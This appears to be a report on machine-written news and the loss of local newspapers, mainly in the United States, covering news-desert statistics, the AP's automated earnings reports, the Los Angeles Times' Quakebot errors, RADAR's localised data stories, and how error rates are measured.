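# Machine-written news and local information: what a decade of cases shows

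## Local news loss and how machines write news

Automated journalism is news text that software produces, with people writing little or none of each story. News organisations have published such text routinely since 2014. They began with template systems, which insert values from a data feed into sentences that people wrote in advance. Since about 2022 they have also used large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Over the same years many places, especially in the United States, lost the newspapers that had covered their councils, schools and courts. Some publishers and technology companies now offer machine-written text as a substitute. Whether it can replace those newspapers depends on what kind of reporting was lost and what the software can do with the material it receives.

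### Counting news deserts

A news desert is a place with no professional, locally based source of news. The most widely quoted American figures come from the Medill School of Journalism at Northwestern University, whose researchers list the news outlets in each of the country's 3,144 counties every year. Metzger (2025), in *State of Local News Report*, reported just over 150 counties without any in 2005 and 206 in 2024. By October 2026 the number had reached 238. The Medill Local News Initiative's podcast episode *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) put the rise over the previous year at 26 counties. That is the largest one-year rise in at least five years, according to Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026).

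A rise of 26 implies 212 news deserts in 2025, but many accounts of that year's report give 213. Both numbers come from Medill. The web introduction, *The State of Local News 2025* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2025), gives 213, as did the findings Medill first released, which also listed 1,524 counties with a single news source. In the full report, Metzger gives 212 and 1,525. Each pair adds up to 1,737 counties, so the researchers most likely found one working outlet in a county they had first listed as having none. The 2026 edition also counts commercial television newsrooms for the first time, but this cannot explain the increase in deserts, because adding a category of outlet can only take counties off the list.

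Some writers use the term "news desert" more loosely. Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, wrote that 50 million people live in news deserts, a figure that includes people in counties with one news outlet as well as those with none. In most of the counties with one outlet, the remaining outlet is a weekly newspaper.

Under the Medill Local News Initiative's *Methodology* (2025), researchers deciding what counts as a local news source look for coverage of local government meetings and of a community's "critical information needs". That phrase comes from work for the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator. In a 2012 literature review for the commission, Lewis Friedland, Philip Napoli and colleagues named eight such needs: emergencies and risks, health and welfare, education, transport, economic opportunities, the environment, civic information and political information.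 When the Medill researchers count networks of digital sites, they leave out news aggregators, community message boards and "AI-generated content farms", which mass-produce machine-written text. A content farm therefore cannot end a news desert in these figures, however much it publishes about a county.

The test is original reporting, meaning facts that someone gathered first-hand by interviewing people, attending events, observing or examining records, regardless of which tool wrote the sentences. Patch, a national network, had more than 11,000 local sites in 2025, too many for anyone to read, so the Medill Local News Initiative wrote a program that collected the ten latest stories from each site. It counted a site as active if at least two of those stories were originally reported and had appeared within the past month. Only 535 Patch sites made it into the database; almost all the others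 carried aggregated news briefs. A site could still count if eight of the ten stories were machine-written summaries, as long as a reporter supplied the other two.

Counties are also a coarse unit. Kennedy (2025), in *Digital startups are a bright spot*, objected that in Massachusetts one small town may have a strong outlet while the next town has nothing. Metzger's findings support this objection. Almost 70 percent of the papers that vanished after 2005 were in predominantly urban counties, which usually had other outlets left, while almost 80 percent of the deserts are rural. The count of deserts can also overstate isolation, because public radio signals from elsewhere reach 82 percent of desert counties when repeater stations are included.

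Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) reports 7.8 "local journalist equivalents" per 100,000 residents nationally, compared with about 40 journalists in 2002. In the first three months of 2026, nearly 77 percent of counties had no local education coverage and 76 percent had none on health. Yet fewer than 8 percent of counties are news deserts by Medill's definition. Rebuild Local News campaigns for public support of local journalism, and its index may well miss some small weeklies, but the size of the gap suggests that many counties have an outlet and still have nobody covering the schools.

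### Why papers close

The United States had 8,891 newspapers in 2005 and 5,419 in 2025, by Metzger's count. For the 2026 edition, the researchers recorded another 170 closures and mergers, up from 148 in the previous edition. Fischer's *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive* (2026) describes this as a roughly 15 percent faster pace of loss, but the two counts may cover periods of different lengths. The Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) dates the 170 closures to between July 2025 and August 2026. If both of those months count in full, that is fourteen months, or about 2.8 papers a week, which is about the same rate as 148 papers over twelve months. The jump in news deserts is better evidence of a bad year. Papers may have closed at much the same rate as before, with more of them the last outlet in their county.

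Newspaper jobs have disappeared faster than newspaper titles. More than 270,000 jobs were lost between 2005 and 2024, over three-quarters of the total, leaving 91,550. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, from reportearth, quotes a separate monthly government series that fell from 85,700 in December 2024 to a preliminary 78,800 a year later. The two series differ in their job totals, but both show a decline of 7 or 8 percent a year.

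The oldest cause is lost advertising. Print advertising had paid for American newspapers for about a century. Within a few years of 2005, that model began to collapse as classified ads moved to free websites and other advertisers moved to search engines and social media. Chains then bought the weakened papers and merged them. Metzger counted 3,995 newspaper owners in 2005 and just under 1,900 in 2025. Near Boston, Gannett, the largest chain, largely merged its suburban papers into a single website. Around Los Angeles, Freedom Communications closed many community weeklies during the 2010s.

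Most papers that close now belong to smaller owners. In the latest year, Fischer reported, the ten largest companies accounted for less than 10 percent of closures, midsize private chains for more than 40 percent and small independent owners for about a third. Many of these owners are near retirement and cannot find a buyer. The *Wasatch Wave* in Utah closed in 2025 after 136 years, when its long-time owners retired. Other owners cannot survive another loss of income. The *Aurelia Star* in Iowa closed after the county board voted not to publish public notices in it. According to Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), newsprint prices rose by nearly 18 percent over the past year, and web traffic to local papers has fallen by half.

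Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen papers in southern Illinois and elsewhere in the state in June 2026, and a 130-mile stretch across five southern counties now has essentially no local journalism. The nearest regional paper, the *Southern Illinoisan*, has three news reporters for an area that the Medill Local News Initiative compares to Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

Language models explain very little of the decline in local newspapers. Penelope Abernathy, who began the count at the University of North Carolina, reported in mid-2022 that the United States had lost about 2,500 papers since 2005. By 2025 the total was close to 3,500, so roughly 70 percent of the loss came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

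The Medill Local News Initiative counted about 300 new outlets in five years, 75 of them in the most recent year. Most are digital, and they open where readers and donors have money. Metzger found that more than 90 percent of digital-only local sites are in metropolitan counties, and that the counties that support them tend to be richer and better educated than average. Median household income in the desert counties was $61,595, against $77,719 nationally, and on average less than half of their residents could get the fastest fixed-line internet. It is hard to pay a newsroom's salaries in such places, so stories that cost almost nothing to produce look attractive there.

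### What follows when a paper closes

Newspapers tend to close in places that are already in decline, so comparing places with and without a newspaper proves little about the effects of losing one. Rebuild Local News reports, for instance, that states with fewer local journalists pay 17 percent more for municipal borrowing, but those states may differ in many other ways that lenders care about.

*Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), by Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy, dealt with the problem more carefully. It compared the interest that local governments paid on their bonds before and after a newspaper closed with the interest paid in similar counties that had kept their papers. Borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after a closure, or about $650,000 for an average bond issue. Government wages and deficits also rose. The paper's explanation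 is that officials spend less carefully when no reporter is watching, and lenders charge for the added risk.

*The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), by Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson, has the longest record on turnout. It examines how voting changed when American daily newspapers opened or closed between 1869 and 2004. One additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and most of the effect came from the first newspaper in a market. This finding is directly relevant to news deserts, which have lost their last newspaper. However, the main estimates cover only 1869 to 1928. After radio and television arrived, the effect on presidential turnout shrank, though the effect on congressional turnout stayed about the same.

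More recently, in *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (2018), Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway compared counties that had lost a newspaper with statistically similar counties that had not. They found that split-ticket voting, in which a person backs different parties for different offices, fell by 1.9 percent after a closure. They interpret this as a sign that people who lose local news rely instead on national news and party labels.

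These effects are modest and may have different causes. If lenders respond to monitoring, someone has to attend the meeting and ask for the accounts, and officials have to know that someone is doing so. Turnout might respond to more basic information, such as a reliable list of who is standing and what is on the ballot. Software has a better chance of supplying that list than of doing the monitoring.

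### How a template system writes

A template system starts from structured data, such as a table in which every value has a label. To cover county unemployment, for example, a journalist first writes a sentence with gaps, such as "Unemployment in [county] [rose/fell] to [rate] percent in [month]", and adds rules for choosing between the alternatives. When the government publishes new figures, the software reads one row of the table, say 4.6 percent this March and 4.1 percent last March. It subtracts last year's rate from this year's to get 0.5 points, and a rule selects "rose" because the result is greater than zero. Another rule might add a second sentence if the rate is the highest in five years. The software fills the gaps, then does the same for the next county, so an afternoon of writing can produce three thousand stories.

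Every word in such a story comes from the table or from a person, and a template cannot invent a quotation. Its errors come from the same two sources. If the feed has a wrong number, the story repeats it as fact, because the software cannot check whether an unemployment rate is plausible. If a value is missing, the text may have a gap or a stray zero. The journalist may also have failed to foresee a case, such as a rate that did not change, a county that merged with its neighbour, or a company whose share price halved only because it split its stock. These errors tend to repeat in every story that meets the same condition, which makes them embarrassingly numerous but fairly easy to trace. One repair to the rule or the feed stops them all.

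### How a language model writes

An LLM needs no table. Its input, the prompt, is ordinary text: an instruction such as "write a 300-word news story", usually with some material attached, perhaps a press release or the transcript of a council meeting. The software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every token that might come next, the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again with the longer text. For a prompt *s* and a story of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole story is the product of these steps:

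P(w₁, …, wₙ | s) = P(w₁ | s) × P(w₂ | s, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | s, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this product measures whether a statement is true. Training generally makes true continuations more likely, because much of the training text is accurate and later rounds of training reward correct answers. But a fact in the finished story may come from the attached document or from patterns the model learned in training, and the prose reads the same either way. If the press release leaves out the school superintendent's name, the model may supply a plausible one. This is called fabrication, which means producing a fact, quotation or source that appears in none of the inputs.

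Local news suits this method poorly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues analysed arbitrary facts that no pattern can predict, such as people's birthdays. They showed that if a fifth of these facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has had only its basic training should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The name of a county clerk, or the vote on a sewer bond in a town of 2,000, is that kind of fact. The result concerns recall from training, so the risk is lower when the right document is in the prompt and the model only has to rewrite it.

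Rewriting also introduces errors. A model may give a remark to the wrong speaker in a long transcript, treat two people with the same surname as one, report a proposal as a decision, or leave out the one item residents would have cared about. The same prompt can also produce a sound story on one run and a faulty one on the next, because models usually choose tokens partly at random, so correcting one article does not prevent errors in the next. Newsrooms can reduce these errors, but not eliminate them, by having the model search for documents, running a second model as a checker, or using the LLM only to pull figures from a document and a template to write the sentences. A checker can only compare a story with the records it has.

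### Measuring errors

An error rate is the share of stories, or of checked claims, that somebody found to be wrong. Publishers often calculate it by dividing the number of corrections readers asked for by the number of stories. That figure is the product of how often stories are wrong, how often readers notice, and how often those who notice complain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stories contain an error, readers notice one error in five, and one in ten of those readers complains. The publisher then hears of two errors and can truthfully report a complaint rate of 0.2 percent. A county with no other outlet has no rival reporters to notice the other 98 errors.

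Staff who check stories internally find more errors, but only of the kinds they look for. If they compare the numbers in those same stories with the original feed, they might find 30 wrong figures, a rate of 3 percent, and miss every misleading headline. If they check drafts before publication, readers will see fewer of the errors they find. Outside auditors usually also count missing context, weak sourcing and misattributed quotations, so they could arrive at 10 percent or more for the same 1,000 stories. They may also have picked their sample because it already looked suspicious, in which case the rate does not apply to everything the publisher puts out.

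A reported error rate depends as much on the unit counted as on who does the checking. If each claim has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then a story with 20 claims has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). For the same set of such stories, an auditor could correctly report an error rate of 1 percent by counting claims or 18 percent by counting stories.

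Human journalism has the same difficulty, which makes a very low machine error rate look less impressive. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, sent stories from 14 American newspapers to their sources and reported in 2005 that the sources found errors in 61 percent of local news and feature stories. In 2007, he reported that the newspapers had corrected fewer than 2 percent of 1,220 articles in which sources had identified factual errors.

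## Templates at the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times

The Associated Press (AP) is a cooperative that supplies stories to the American news organisations that own it. During the cutbacks of the 2000s, it stopped covering many smaller companies that mattered mainly to readers of its members' local papers. By 2014 its reporters were producing about 300 earnings reports a quarter, short items on the profit and revenue a listed company has just announced. That July the AP began producing them with a template system, and within six months it was publishing ten times as many. Although the project had unusually good data, its best-known error came from the data feed. The false earthquake stories that the Los Angeles Times published with a simpler system also came from a data feed.

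### How the AP automated earnings reports

Analysts at Zacks Investment Research went through regulatory filings, share prices and press releases and put the figures the AP had requested into a custom feed. Wordsmith, a program from the North Carolina company Automated Insights, then turned the figures into a story of 150 to 300 words within seconds. The AP also invested in Automated Insights, so its editors were vouching for a supplier that it partly owned. Colford reports the investment in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, the AP's announcement of the project.

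Journalists did most of their work before the software wrote any stories. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how Philana Patterson, an assistant business editor at the AP, and her colleagues worked out which storylines the figures could support. A reporter knows roughly when a company's results are far from what analysts expected, but the AP had to give Wordsmith exact ranges, which determined the wording and whether a missed forecast went into the headline. The AP left out the more analytical material that other Wordsmith customers used, because Patterson's team feared that the added complexity would cause errors.

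Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) reprints a typical automated AP story. In January 2015 Apple announced a profit of $3.06 per share, more than the average of $2.60 expected by analysts Zacks surveyed, so the headline read "Apple tops Street 1Q forecasts". The AP published the story within minutes of Apple's announcement. Its last lines named Automated Insights as the producer and Zacks as the source of the data. Lou Ferrara, the managing editor in charge, wanted this disclosure on every automated story, but he told Poynter (2014) that he could not make every customer keep it.

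According to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*, which reports on a talk by Ferrara, he began testing in December 2012, and a team of five reporters later compared the software's drafts with the companies' press releases. When the system went live in July 2014, 19 months after testing began, editors still read every story before publication. In October the AP began sending stories straight to its customers, and after that nobody at the AP read most of them first. But in 2015 AP staff still always added reporting to stories about 80 of the largest companies and reviewed those about another 220.

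By January 2015 the AP was producing more than 3,000 earnings stories a quarter. Ferrara gave the figure as 3,700 later that year, and academic researchers who worked with the AP counted more than 4,000 by the end of the year. The number then stopped growing and may have fallen slightly. Lisa Gibbs, who led the AP's automation work, gave a figure of about 3,700 in a 2018 interview with Depp (*AI Promising More, Better Reporting From AP*).

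The AP also said that automation had freed 20 percent of staff time, but its editors differed on what the 20 percent was a share of. Patterson told White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, that it was 20 percent of the time staff had spent on earnings reports, while Ferrara described it as 20 percent of the whole business desk's time. Gibbs later put the saving at three full-time posts, which fits Ferrara's version better. In Patterson's version, three posts would be a fifth of the time spent on earnings, so fifteen people would have been working full-time on 300 short stories a quarter, or twenty each.

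Three posts is a small saving for an organisation of the AP's size, but Gibbs credited automation with giving one reporter the time to visit stem cell clinics and write about how little oversight they had. She also said in 2018 that the AP had cut no jobs because of the project.

### What the AP said about errors

Patterson acknowledged "a fair number of errors" during testing but did not describe them. When ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, used a rival program to write profiles of 52,000 schools, most of the early drafts also contained errors, usually because a figure was in the wrong part of the story. Editors marked up the drafts, and developers changed the code to prevent the same mistakes from recurring.

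After the launch, Patterson called mistakes rare and said that nearly all of them began with a wrong number in the feed. By the time of the 2015 Nieman Reports article, the AP had traced only two published errors to the algorithm itself. Patterson said the overall error rate was lower than human writers' had been but declined to give exact figures. Ferrara told Columbia Journalism Review that errors had fallen from about 7 percent of earnings reports to about 1 percent.

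The AP has never published an audited error rate, and Ferrara did not explain where these numbers came from. He attributed most of the improvement to fewer typos and transposed digits, which suggests that the AP was counting such mistakes and perhaps little else. Even allowing for how short and simple earnings reports are, the AP's 7 percent for its own reporters must use a much narrower definition of error than Scott Maier's 61 percent for local newspaper stories.

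The two sets of figures are at least compatible. At 3,000 stories a quarter, a 1 percent error rate means 120 wrong stories a year. If only two errors came from the algorithm, the data feed caused almost all the rest. Columbia Journalism Review found that a web search for corrections to Automated Insights stories returned thousands of results, most of them for small errors such as the location of a company's headquarters. The number of results is a poor measure of the error rate, because many websites republish each AP story and a single correction can appear many times.

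### The Netflix share split

On 15 July 2015 Netflix announced a second-quarter profit of 6 cents per share. Analysts had expected about 4 cents, and the shares rose sharply. The AP's automated story had the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts" and gave the expected profit as 32 cents. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* explained the same day that Netflix had just split its stock, giving investors seven shares for every one they had held. The 32-cent forecast applied to the old shares and was equivalent to between 4 and 5 cents per new share.

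The split caused a second false statement later in the story. According to Business Insider's *Humans*, it reported that Netflix's share price had fallen 71 percent since the start of the year. The price had gone from around $700 on Tuesday to around $98 on Wednesday, when the new shares began trading. A 71 percent fall to $98 implies a starting price of about $340, which was the price of an old share in January. That is equivalent to about $48 for a new share, so an investor who had held on since January had roughly doubled their money.

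Patterson said it was wrong to blame automation, because the analysts' data should have reflected the split: "If the data's bad you get a bad story". Bad data did cause the error, but the AP could have stopped the story without better data. Wordsmith had no rule for holding back a story with an extreme value, such as a 71 percent fall at a company like Netflix. Such a rule would only have to send unusual stories to an editor, so it could work without any information about share splits.

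Michael Liedtke, an AP technology writer, covered the same results that evening. He correctly reported that earnings were two cents above forecasts but got the date of the split wrong, and the AP corrected his story as well (Liedtke, *Correction*). His error would have misled almost nobody, whereas the automated story presented a good quarter to investors as a bad one.

The AP corrected the automated story as it would a reporter's. Most of the websites that carried it, including those of CNBC and the Los Angeles Times, soon showed the right figures. Some uncorrected copies stayed online because the AP cannot change a story on a customer's website. A wire service's error rate therefore understates how many wrong pages readers can find. The Netflix error came to light within hours because other outlets were reporting the same results correctly. Few of the small companies the AP had just begun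 to cover received that kind of scrutiny.

### An earthquake from 1925

The Los Angeles Times built its own template system, Quakebot, to report earthquakes. When the US Geological Survey emails an alert for an earthquake above a certain size, the program copies the time, place and magnitude into a prepared text and saves a draft for an editor to publish. In 2014 Quakebot made the paper the first to report a magnitude 4.4 earthquake. Ken Schwencke, the journalist who wrote the program, felt the shaking at 6:27 a.m., found the draft ready and had the story online by 6:30.

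The editor's check had failed once before the best-known error. In May 2015 sensors in northern California picked up waves from large earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the USGS wrongly reported three earthquakes in California with magnitudes from 4.8 to 5.5. Quakebot wrote a story about each, and the Los Angeles Times published all three. Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that the reports could have been checked against an independent source, the USGS's count of tweets containing the word "earthquake". The count was zero per minute for the three false alarms and 56 per minute for the real earthquake off Japan.

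On 21 June 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology corrected the recorded location of an earthquake that had destroyed much of Santa Barbara on 29 June 1925. The USGS web pages showed the correction properly, but the email notification system changed the year from 1925 to 2025 and treated the record as a new event. Subscribers received an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake about ten miles from Santa Barbara.

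The Los Angeles Times published its story at 4:52 p.m., one minute after the alert, and a tweet went out automatically, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017). An earthquake of that size would have shaken millions of people, and readers soon began asking why nobody had felt it. By 4:55 the paper had added a note to the story saying the report was wrong. It deleted the tweet and explained publicly that Quakebot had relied on a faulty alert. The USGS said on Twitter shortly after sending the alert that it was false, but its emailed correction took about an hour.

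The paper was then fairly open about what had happened. iMediaEthics reproduced the paper's timed updates, which ran into the following day and explained the origin of the error in more detail each time. The USGS changed its procedure to require a person to confirm such alerts before they go out. It is less clear whether an editor checked the story. The paper's spokesperson told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews each Quakebot story before publication. If that happened here, the review took less than a minute and missed a date eight years in the future. The Anchorage Daily News account, however, describes publication as automatic.

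Few other newsrooms made the same mistake, which the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* attributes to the date on the alert. CBS News noted that the emails also carried a standing warning that no seismologist had reviewed them. A single rule in Quakebot rejecting any earthquake dated in the future would have prevented the error. That rule would not have helped in May 2015, when the alerts gave the wrong locations but correct dates.

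Speed was the reason for these risks, but readers may have gained little from it. One of the paper's later updates explained that people in Los Angeles would have felt a real earthquake off Santa Barbara before the emailed alert arrived. Quakebot could not have warned them, so waiting two or three minutes to see whether anyone had felt the shaking would have made almost no difference to readers, although the paper would have lost its chance to be first.

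### Lower error rates, more wrong stories

A publisher that automates can lower its error rate and still publish more mistakes. Suppose, using invented error rates, that reporters write 300 stories a quarter and get 2 percent wrong, while software writes 3,000 and gets 0.5 percent wrong. The number of wrong stories rises from 6 to 15. With ten times as many stories, the error rate would have to fall to a tenth of what it was, or 0.2 percent, to keep the number at 6.

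Ferrara's unaudited figures show the same pattern. Seven percent of 300 stories is 21 stories with errors a quarter, and 1 percent of 3,000 is 30. Readers are still better off with 2,970 correct stories than with 279, but less so if the added errors concern companies that nobody else covers, because a wrong figure may then never be corrected.

An average error rate also doesn't show how a template system's errors are distributed over time. Human errors are mostly independent. One reporter transposes two digits on Monday, and another misreads a press release on Thursday. Automated stories all pass through the same feed and the same rules, so one fault affects every story that depends on it, and they go out before anyone has noticed the first error. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the data supplier switches two columns for a tenth of the companies on the AP's list. In that quarter,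 300 of 3,000 stories are wrong. If the system then runs for another nineteen quarters without an error, its average error rate over the five years is 0.5 percent.

The AP adopted spot checks once it stopped reading every story. Random checks should catch a broken feed quickly but will usually miss a case like Netflix, where an unusual event spoils a single story. If an editor reads 30 stories picked at random and a tenth of all stories are wrong, the chance of finding at least one bad story is 96 percent (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 0.5 percent are wrong, the chance is 14 percent (1 − 0.995³⁰). Automatic limits on implausible values are better at catching such isolated errors.

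The accuracy of automated stories depends on the data feed. Zacks has analysts who read the filings, but few subjects have a comparable source. Columbia Journalism Review's *Computational Campaign Coverage* describes a project in which researchers published nearly 22,000 election stories in English and German without human checks. They reported a high error rate and traced most of the errors to the source data. The AP had similar trouble when it tried to automate stories about lower-division college sport, where coaches often enter the statistics and nobody verifies them strictly.

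### Did the extra coverage matter?

To test whether the AP's 3,000 additional earnings reports were useful, three accounting researchers, Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu, studied trading in the shares of companies that the AP had not covered before. The effect of a news story is usually hard to separate from that of the event it reports, as Simmons (2017) explains in an account of the study for Stanford's business school. Here the AP had started covering the companies because software had made it cheap, not because their results had become more newsworthy. The stories also contained nothing new, since they used only public information and came out a few hours after the company's own press release.

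The AP added companies in stages between October 2014 and the end of 2015, which gave the researchers a comparison group at each stage. They measured how much trading around earnings announcements changed for companies that had begun to receive automated stories, and subtracted the change over the same period for companies that had not. If trading rose by 15 percent in the first group and 4 percent in the second, for example, they would attribute 11 points to the stories. The AP generally started with larger companies rather than choosing the order at random, so the researchers checked whether trading in the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and for nearly all of them it had.

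The published study covers 2,268 companies with a median market value of $250 million, according to the Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*. Once automated coverage began, abnormal trading volume after an earnings announcement rose by 11 percent on average. An early draft put the increase at about 38 percent, a figure that still circulates because Nieman Lab reported it. Investors could also trade more shares without moving the price. The extra trading seems to have come mainly from private individuals. Professional investors had acted on the numbers long before the stories appeared, and the stories did not change how quickly the share price reflected the news.

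This is good evidence that rewriting public information can be useful. The companies' results were already public, but people behaved differently once a short, readable account appeared on the sites they used. The same might hold for a school's test scores or a county's budget, which few residents will look up.

It is much weaker evidence that automation can replace a lost newspaper. American securities law requires listed companies to publish their results every quarter, and Zacks then pays people to organize the figures. No law produces a comparable feed about what a council discussed or whom a sheriff's deputies arrested and why. More trading also does not mean anyone was watching the companies more closely. An automated story repeats what the company announced, including any misstated profits. DeHaan himself warned that source data are easy to manipulate.

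The AP had not intended the stories to stand alone. Ferrara argued in 2014 that three paragraphs about a company were better than none, particularly if a local paper used them as a starting point. The *Battle Creek Enquirer* in Michigan built on the AP's earnings story about Kellogg, one of the town's most important employers, and its own reporters added what the results might mean for Battle Creek. In a news desert, the three paragraphs can still reach readers through a national website, but there is no local reporter to add to them.

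### The AP's use of automation now

In 2016 an AP executive spoke of automating 80 percent of the agency's content by 2020, though a spokeswoman later conceded that this was probably unrealistic. AP's uses of automation since then have been more modest. The Associated Press' *Applying automation in the newsroom* lists earnings stories, game previews and recaps, transcription and translation. Gibbs said in 2018 that the earnings stories involved no artificial intelligence, since journalists wrote the templates and the software learned nothing.

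The AP has been more cautious with language models than with templates. Its first experiments were Spanish translations, summaries and suggested headlines, all of which its staff edited, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. In July 2026, MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* reported rules that also allow early research and document summaries but require a journalist to review everything AI produces. By contrast, the AP has published most of its automated earnings reports without anyone reading them first since October 2014. The difference makes sense because a few months of testing can show how a template will handle ordinary data, but not how a language model will.

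The AP's business has moved away from the local papers that the earnings project was partly meant to keep as customers. In April 2026 it offered buyouts to some of its American journalists, more than 120 of them by their union's count. Fortune's *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* (2026) connects the offer to the agency's shift from newspapers towards visual journalism and income from companies investing in AI. In December 2026 the AP announced a commercial agreement to supply news to users of Apple's assistant, Siri AI.

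## Local stories from data: RADAR and Gannett's sports reports

The AP could automate earnings reports because another company's analysts turned each filing into a clean data feed. Few local newsrooms can pay for anything similar, so most local automation uses data that somebody already collects for another purpose. RADAR, a British news agency that has been publishing since 2018, turns official statistics into a separate story for each area. Lede AI, a program from a small newsroom in Ohio, turns scores that fans send in from high school games into short match reports. Both systems use templates. Gannett tried Lede AI in August 2023 and suspended it the same month, after readers found unfinished sentences and mocked the prose.

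### How RADAR localises national statistics

The Press Association, Britain's national news agency (now PA Media), set up RADAR ("Reporters And Data And Robots") with Urbs Media, a London startup. In 2017 the partners received €706,000 from a Google fund for digital journalism, according to *Press Association is using artificial intelligence to help local news organisations*. The project description, Google News Initiative's *RADAR (Round 3)*, gave a target of some 30,000 stories a month. By January 2019 RADAR was producing about 8,000 a month with five data reporters and two editors, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Boosting local news with data journalism and automation* (2019).

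A RADAR reporter starts with an official dataset broken down by area and works out which storylines it could support. The reporter then gathers national background and comment, and writes a template in Arria Studio, which works like a word processor with if-then rules. The software produces a version for each area, typically about 200 in all, and RADAR sends them to its subscribers.

Each reporter writes about two templates a week. With each template covering 200 areas, five reporters produce 2,000 stories a week, which roughly matches the total of 8,000 a month. Those 8,000 stories come from about 40 pieces of reporting. If a template takes half of a 40-hour week, each local version takes an average of six minutes of a reporter's time. Writing from a dataset that covers a single council would take the same 20 hours and yield one story, so RADAR has little reason to use such datasets.

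One bad rule in a template can spoil 200 stories. State of Digital Publishing's *Artificial intelligence-enhanced journalism offers a glimpse of the future* describes three checks RADAR uses to prevent this. One journalist reads a sample of the finished stories, another traces their claims back to the original data, and an editor checks the template's logic for errors and omissions.

The service was free at first. In June 2018 RADAR opened its trial to all British local newsrooms, giving more than 1,000 titles access to its stories, according to PA Media's *More than 1,000 UK regional news titles now have access to stories* (2018). RADAR began charging in January 2019, at a price that depends on how many areas a publisher wants to cover. Eight companies signed up early on, and 329 print, online and broadcast outlets were using the stories, according to PA Media's *RADAR signs its first paying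 subscribers*. A later company profile, RADAR's *Today's best example of AI-powered news*, still reported just over 300 outlets, with more than 500,000 articles filed in total.

RADAR was still publishing in December 2025. In one week that November, it covered nine datasets, including food hygiene ratings, road closures, hospital waiting times, breastfeeding and finds of buried treasure. At 200 versions each, these would make 1,800 stories, close to the weekly output of 2019. RADAR has not grown much and probably never came near 30,000 stories a month.

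### One dataset, two stories

Ofsted, which inspects children's services in England, publishes yearly figures on foster carers. Clara Margotin, a data reporter at RADAR, used them for a story that appeared in many local papers. Margotin (2025), in *Hundreds of households cease fostering in London*, gives the London version, which the Barnet Post published. Totnes Today carried a Devon version that is almost identical except for the local figures:

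| Households fostering for local councils | London | Devon |
|---|---|---|
| Deregistered, year to March 2025 | 270 | 40 |
| Deregistered, previous year | 300 | 55 |
| Newly approved, year to March 2025 | 240 | 10 |
| Newly approved, previous year | 190 | 20 |
| Total, March 2025 | 2,425 | 210 |
| Total, one year earlier | 2,430 | 245 |
| Total, 2020–21 | 3,365 | 450 |

Comparing the two texts shows most of the template's rules. The opening sentence gives the rough size of the first number, with "hundreds" of households leaving in London and "dozens" in Devon. Deregistrations fell in both places, so both stories have "a fall from". New approvals rose in London and dropped in Devon, so one story has "up from 190" and the other "down from 20". The total shrank by 0.2 percent in London, which is "a slight decrease" in the text, and by 14 percent in Devon, which is "a decrease", so the template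 probably drops "slight" at some threshold between those figures. The national figures and the quotations from a charity and a government minister are the same in both.

The local figures match the table, but some of the wording is less reliable. Ofsted rounds its figures to the nearest five, so London's "slight decrease" could be a single household. Ofsted's *Main findings* reported no percentage change for London. Both headlines say that households "cease fostering", but the figure includes households that had moved to an independent agency and were still fostering. If the headline came from RADAR, every paper that used it repeated the mistake.

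The template also did not highlight the most striking local fact. Devon's council lost 53 percent of its fostering households in four years, compared with 28 percent for councils across London. The Devon story gives the household counts, 450 and 210, only near the end and without a percentage. It opens with the year's departures, which had fallen. A reporter in Devon would probably have led with the halving and asked the council to explain it. RADAR could add a rule that moves any fall of more than half to the top, but someone would have to think of it before the stories went out.

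The London version is also only loosely local. The Barnet Post covers one London borough, but the story has no figure for Barnet.

### How newspapers use RADAR's stories

RADAR intends its stories to be publishable as written, but local reporters can also use them as leads. When RADAR audited its stories from October 2018, it found that print publications reworked about half of them and online publications about one in five. JPI Media, a large newspaper chain, told Columbia Journalism Review that it published 95 percent with only minor changes. One RADAR story reported that a quarter of calls to the health service's helpline ended with the caller going to an emergency department, and editors at the Midlands News Association built a page on the pressures facing hospitals around that figure.

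Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling (2023), in *Automated Journalism in UK Local Newsrooms*, interviewed nine journalists and editors who used RADAR regularly, along with two of its employees. Several users found the stories dry, crowded with numbers or too generic, and added quotations from local people. They still valued the service because it saved time. One said getting the same information through freedom of information requests could take up to a month. Another said RADAR helped to "paper over some of the cracks" left by job losses.

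Most of the users accepted RADAR's figures without checking them, and most did not know how the automation worked. They trusted RADAR partly because the Press Association backed it and partly because its data came from government. RADAR's own three checks are therefore often the only ones a story gets. The study included only people who already used the service, so its results leave out newsrooms that had tried it and stopped.

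### Home sales and match reports in Sweden

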